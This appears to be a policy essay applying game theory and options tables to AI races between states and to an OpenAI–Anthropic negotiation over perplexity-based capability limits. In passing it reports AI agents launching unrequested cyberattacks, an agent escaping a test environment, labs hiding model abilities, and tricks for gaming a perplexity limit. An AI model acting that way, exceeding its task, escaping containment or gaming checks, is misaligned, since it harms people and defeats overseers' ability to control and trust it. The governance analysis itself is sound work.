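Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, and Trust is a stag hunt. Subversion arises when the leader is far enough ahead to win even while being careful, but the laggard sees a small chance to overtake it and takes the risk. Subversion can't arise in the invented race because the two states are equally strong.

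To find where Trust begins, let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and σ the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − *e*^−(1−*s*)/σ) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

In a winner-takes-all race between equally matched states with little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1), a state will match its rival's pause only if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It will pause while its rival races only if catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad. If σ doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less tempting when nobody knows whether there is a prize. A smaller winner's advantage also lowers both.

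In the invented race, loss of control is twice as bad as winning is good. At a risk of 15 percent, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Roussel and colleagues' model (with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1) puts them in Trust. The main reason is that racing against a paused rival guarantees victory in the invented race but wins only about 82 percent of the time in theirs. A pause in their model means proceeding with maximum safety, so a paused state can still come first. Whether a moratorium looks rational can therefore depend on what the modeller assumes a paused state is still allowed to do.

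Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but the polls are largely American, and most of the government action dates from 2023 and 2024. Trump's remarks in September 2026 count against this claim. None of the evidence shows what Chinese leaders believe, or what American leaders think Chinese leaders believe.

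The model treats the cost as an objective fact that both states know. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work but expect them to matter. A hypergame like the invented one can represent those differences.

### Convincing a rival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) assume that the United States may build very powerful AI, and ask how it could convince other countries that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. Without such reassurance, a frightened rival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

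This would not stop the race, but it could make losing less frightening. Suppose American promises raised the rival's payoff from losing from −2 to 2. At *p* = 0.3, the rival would need to be about 48 percent sure of American restraint before holding back itself, down from 58 percent. At *p* = 0.1, it would still race, because it would still prefer a payoff of 7 to one of 4.

Patell and Guest discuss signals that an insincere state would lose too much by copying. The invented race shows how these signals work and how they can fail. Suppose South is at 0.3 and will hold back if North convinces it that North will too. If South believes a sincere North, also at 0.3, North moves from −3.2 to 4, a gain of 7.2. A North at 0.1 would exploit South's trust by racing alone, moving from 1.6 to 7, a gain of 5.4. If North loses 6 by sending a signal, only a sincere North will send it.

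But if winning is worth 13 instead of 10, the sincere state gains 6.15 and the pretender 6.75. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the pretender now deters the sincere state as well. Patell and Guest describe a related "power shift problem", in which a sacrifice that looks large today may seem trivial beside what a state could gain with overwhelming power. They also describe a "type shift problem", in which a government's intentions may change because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

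A state gives up less by arranging a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, since a sincere state never incurs it. Patell and Guest call this tying hands. They doubt that public promises would be enough, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might be unable to punish a state that had become so powerful. More ambitious measures would make the harmful action difficult or impossible, but some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

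They are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. A government that doubts whether overwhelming power is possible, or whether the United States would get it or want to use it, may need only a little reassurance to decide against attacking.

### What two rows and a ranking leave out

The invented race treats each state as a single decision-maker with one belief about the danger, but the Internet Governance Project (2026), which studies internet policy, describes American policy as wavering between stories about catastrophic risk and a race with China. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked AI companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models and disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed mandatory export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then lifted them by the end of the month.

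An official who fears loss of control, another who fears China and a third who fears losing an election could all support early access to the models. Averaging their beliefs into one *p* would hide the argument that decides what the government does. An analyst should give the Commerce Department its own row in the options table if it can act independently, and do the same for the companies if they could slow down or speed up by themselves. An options table with two governments in it assumes a national race, but the Internet Governance Project doubts that there is one, since Chinese and American companies share suppliers, customers and technology.

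Public statements are another weak point, because they show each side's position better than they show what it would do if the other side stopped. Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023), in *Narratives of "Tech Wars"*, explain that governments use stories about AI to win support at home and to send signals abroad. Hine thinks that China's cooperative language probably mixes real conviction with diplomacy. American talk of winning may likewise be partly for voters, or a way to get better terms.

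The states may also have options between racing and holding back. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a security interest in AI safety even if it never trusts China or slows down. Cooperation on safety could make a race less deadly. In the invented example, cutting the risk from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the value of racing together from −3.2 to 1.6. It also turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, so although a race would be safer, the states would have less reason to avoid one.

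The risk may also depend on how many states race. Suppose it is 30 percent if both do but only 5 percent if one does, because a lone racer can be more careful. Racing alone is then worth 8.5. Holding back while the other state races is worth −2.9, slightly better than the −3.2 from racing together. Each state would therefore want to do the opposite of the other, as in the game of chicken.

Ranking preferences, as hypergame analysts usually do instead of using numbers, causes the most trouble here. Every *p* between 0.2 and 1 gives the same ranking of the four futures, but a state at 0.21 would have to be 94 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, while a state at 0.9 would need less than 3 percent confidence. States at 0.19 and 0.21 have different rankings, although they almost agree about the danger. The analyst therefore has to record the probability itself when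 that is what the states dispute.

Even that may not be enough, because the 0.2 threshold depends on invented payoffs. A state that counts loss of control as −100 instead of −20 would prefer mutual restraint at any *p* above about 0.055. Two governments could therefore agree that the risk is 10 percent and still be playing different games, because one gives more weight to losing control or less to winning. North should find out whether the two states actually disagree about the risk before it sends scientists to persuade South about it.

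## A worked example with AI companies negotiating limits on capability

In the invented race, each government had to guess what the other believed. In late 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, published enough about their aims that their negotiation is easier to set out in an options table. Both say that AI companies should hold back until they can keep more capable systems under control. They disagree about how to measure capability, and each has commercial reasons to suspect that the other would not stop.

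### How the exchange came about

In June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, backed an international organisation that could slow the leading developers when necessary (*Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

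Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then approach authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published a week later, called for common measurements and incident reporting.

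On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

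In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text and suggested using this score, called perplexity, as a shared measure. He admitted that publishing the record would help competitors. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

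Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He released Anthropic's own figures and said he was eager to collaborate, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

### What the yardstick measures

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then reward it for good answers and completed tasks, which is reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

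exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ₖ).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/8 would score 8. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a score that the labs agreed not to go below.

Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool, but he objects to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Good evidence supports the first objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining score, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a test of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

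In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when perplexity stays the same. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability rose about 52 percent as fast as the overall trend, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit would slow progress by about half at most.

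Gaming the limit is also a problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a very capable model could never predict the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. A less obvious trick would be to assign half the probability in every prediction to a meaningless symbol that never appears in the test. This would halve the probability of each correct piece of text and so double the perplexity, for example from 8 to 16. The lab could later delete the symbol to recover the original model.

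Even so, Larsen and colleagues think the limit would do more good than harm, because somebody would probably notice the worst tricks and the labs could then amend the rule. This is a reasonable argument for a first attempt, but it depends on somebody having enough access to notice the tricks.

### The options table

Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the table needs the American government and a third lab that could build a model beyond the limit and has not agreed to it. This lab could be Google, Meta or a Chinese developer. Google and Meta signed the Accord, but accepting audits doesn't commit a company to stop at a particular score, so the third lab's aims and choices here are assumptions.

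Columns O, A, L and G are the positions of OpenAI, Anthropic, the third lab and the government. Column t is the threatened future. An *s* marks an entry with a published source and an *a* marks an assumption. "Open" means the party makes no demand about that option.

| | O | A | L | G | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** stop at an agreed limit | yes (s) | yes (s) | open (a) | open (a) | no (a) |
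| **OpenAI:** accept a limit on reinforcement learning too | no (a) | yes (a) | open (a) | open (a) | no (a) |
| **Anthropic:** stop at an agreed limit | yes (s) | yes (s) | open (a) | open (a) | no (a) |
| **Anthropic:** accept a limit on perplexity alone | yes (a) | no (s) | open (a) | open (a) | no (a) |
| **Third lab:** stop at the same limit | yes (s) | yes (s) | no (a) | open (a) | no (a) |
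| **Government:** make the limits law | open (a) | yes (s) | no (a) | no (s) | no (s) |

OpenAI's sourced entries come from Altman and Brockman, who want every leading lab to join. Anthropic's come from Kaplan's objections and Amodei's essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits, but he rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. The government's two sourced entries come from Basu's account of the Accord.

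Only 10 of the 30 entries have a source, and only one of those is in the fallback column. Companies publish what they want more readily than what they will do if they don't get it. OpenAI's fallback is particularly uncertain. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. If that is right, OpenAI has stopped on its own at least once, although a temporary pause after an accident is easier than accepting a permanent limit.

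### Deriving the dilemmas

The version 2.5 definitions suit this case because they depend on what parties say and what others doubt. Suppose that each lab doubts the other's promise to stop and that everyone believes every refusal in the table.

These doubts are also assumptions, but both labs could find reasons for them. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

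**Stopping at an agreed limit.** OpenAI and Anthropic both want OpenAI to stop, so the only question is whether it would. OpenAI therefore has a cooperation dilemma, because it has to make its promise believable, and Anthropic has a trust dilemma. Anthropic's promise creates the same two dilemmas with the roles reversed. All four dilemmas would exist even if perplexity measured capability perfectly.

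The labs have already exchanged something of value by publishing their scores, and Kaplan describes Anthropic's release as a response in kind. This is some evidence of goodwill, but it does little to remove doubt about whether the labs would stop, since a lab that planned to break the limit could publish the same figures just as easily.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about which measure of capability to use. Anthropic wants OpenAI to accept a limit on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI refuses. Anthropic believes the refusal, so it has a persuasion dilemma. OpenAI has one too, because it wants Anthropic to accept perplexity as the only measure and believes Anthropic's refusal. More trust would not resolve either dilemma, because each lab already believes what the other says.

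Adding the third lab gives each of the other two another persuasion dilemma, because both want it to stop and believe that it won't. They also have a sufficiency dilemma. Their fallback is to keep racing, but the third lab already faces that race and, by assumption, prefers it to a limit, so threatening to continue won't persuade it to stop.

**Passing a law** also gives Anthropic a persuasion dilemma, because it wants legislation and the government prefers self-regulation. Anthropic's fallback is again to keep building, which puts little pressure on a president who wants American companies to dominate AI. This gives Anthropic a second sufficiency dilemma. OpenAI is assumed in the table to make no demand about a law, so it has neither dilemma on this issue.

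| | From doubt about a shared aim | From a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Cooperation and trust, with Anthropic | Persuasion over the yardstick; persuasion and sufficiency with the third lab |
| **Anthropic** | Cooperation and trust, with OpenAI | Persuasion over the yardstick; persuasion and sufficiency with the third lab and with the government |
| **Third lab** | None | None |
| **Government** | None | None |

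The two empty rows deserve as much attention as the Bosnian Serbs' row did in the Sarajevo crisis, because OpenAI and Anthropic could settle everything between themselves without giving the third lab or the government any reason to change position.

### Changing one entry

The weakest assumption in the table is that OpenAI refuses a limit on reinforcement learning. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and himself listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. He also said that scores are hard to compare between labs, that perplexity is detached from tests people can act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. He and Kaplan may therefore be much closer than the table suggests.

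If OpenAI's position in the second row is "yes", the two labs agree about that option, so Anthropic's persuasion dilemma over the yardstick disappears. OpenAI's dilemma also disappears, since it no longer needs Anthropic to accept the narrower limit.

But OpenAI has now made another promise, which Anthropic may doubt. If it does, OpenAI faces a second cooperation dilemma and Anthropic a second trust dilemma. This promise could be harder to check than the first, because the labs have not agreed on a score for reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), written before Kaplan's reply, complains that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but did not name a concrete one. A broader measure would therefore replace an open disagreement with another promise that somebody has to verify.

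An analyst could find out which table is right by asking OpenAI what "other measurements" means, which would be more useful than further argument about perplexity.

### Ways out of the dilemmas

A better measure would address only the disagreement over how to measure capability. The labs could combine perplexity with a general test of capability, or limit improvements in training methods as well, as Larsen and colleagues recommend. Anthropic could also accept perplexity as a temporary rule and list the changes it wants later. It would give up less by doing so if the limit had an expiry date.

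Outside verification deals with the doubt by adding a row to the table, in which OpenAI can admit evaluators with the same access as its employees. Amodei calls such access the key to verifying any commitment and compares it to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI might agree to something similar, since Altman backed independent auditors in September, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

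If evaluators could confirm that both labs had stopped, all four dilemmas of cooperation and trust would disappear. If they could check only Anthropic, OpenAI could trust Anthropic's promise, but Anthropic would still have no way to verify OpenAI's.

Evaluators could also make perplexity a better measure by reading the training code and data and by running extra training to bring out abilities a lab had hidden, as Larsen and colleagues suggest. This would answer part of Kaplan's objection about gaming. It would not settle every case, because a lab might have honest reasons for changing how it splits text into tokens or what it trains a model to predict.

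Neither of these changes puts pressure on the third lab, but a law would. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, so the government's "no" in the table may be less firm than it looks. If Anthropic came to doubt that "no", its persuasion dilemma with the government would become a rejection dilemma for the government. The government would then have to convince Anthropic that it really opposed a law.

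The table omits another option for the government, which is to permit an agreement between the labs without imposing one. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, so this could help. Permission should be a smaller request than a law, and both labs could ask for it together.

Congress might need its own row, because it could debate a law whatever the White House preferred. Adding a party that can do something the others can't often works better than repeating a demand to a party that feels no pressure. Adding Congress would also partly address Karpf's doubt that the AI industry should regulate itself at all.

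### Questions the table cannot answer

The option "Stop at an agreed limit" leaves open the hardest question, where the limit should be. OpenAI might say yes with a score in mind that it expects to reach in two years, while Anthropic says yes thinking of one that both labs will reach next spring. Once anyone proposes a number, the analyst should replace the option with one that states that number and ask everybody again.

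The table also doesn't show how the temptation to break the agreement changes over time. Under a perplexity limit, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Suppose they did so at the old pace and Ivanov's 52 percent applied to the leading labs. After a year, the models in use would have advanced by about six months and the available methods by twelve. A lab that broke the agreement could then gain almost six months at once, and that possible gain would grow the longer the agreement held.

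Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang and point out that others could also steal it. They add that the overhang makes the limit harmful only if the later rush outweighs the time gained. In the table, a promise that OpenAI and Anthropic both believe in January may therefore be much less believable by December, so evaluators would have to stay rather than visit once.

The table also can't show what either lab would privately settle for. OpenAI may be willing to accept a limit on reinforcement learning but be saving that concession for later, and Anthropic may be doing the same with a limit on perplexity.

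### Role-play and forecasting debates

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the future of AI, people play governments and AI companies. Over several rounds, they choose policies and research, negotiate with one another and see how AI develops as a result. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

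They found that races between players were destabilising and that company and national interests were hard to align. International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did challenges to their robustness. Cybersecurity often mattered, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically.

The exercise helps reveal conflicts of interest and doubts about what others will do. A group playing the 2026 negotiation might discover that the third lab joins when its customers demand it, or that a lab breaks the limit as soon as it falls behind. Players can also invent new options, whereas an options table can only record those somebody has already thought of.

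The findings are weaker as a forecast because they rest on what facilitators noticed, without a comparison group, and because the designers' rules partly determine how dangerous a race is. Green could score his role-plays against the outcomes of past disputes, but nobody can do that yet for a game about AI systems that do not exist yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a different approach, asking people who disagree about AI risk to work out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, put it at 0.12 percent.

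The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer term. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to one of the leading cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project.

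The two groups' forecasts were closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30 percent for severe harm from AI within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Severe harm included extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm might come. A table of promises and threats would not have shown this, since nobody in the project was bargaining over what anyone should do.

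OpenAI and Anthropic could examine their disagreement over the yardstick in the same way. Researchers from each company could separately forecast the rate of capability growth over the next year, as a percentage of the recent rate, if perplexity stayed fixed. Suppose OpenAI's researchers said 20 percent and Anthropic's said 80. The companies would then disagree about a fact, and experiments with smaller models might bring their forecasts closer together.

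If both said 50 percent, the disagreement would have to come from somewhere else. One company might think that halving the speed was enough and the other might not. Or one might be better at reinforcement learning and expect to gain from a limit that didn't restrict it. That company's forecasters would have no reason to mention this, but a rival playing the company in a role-play might well think of it.
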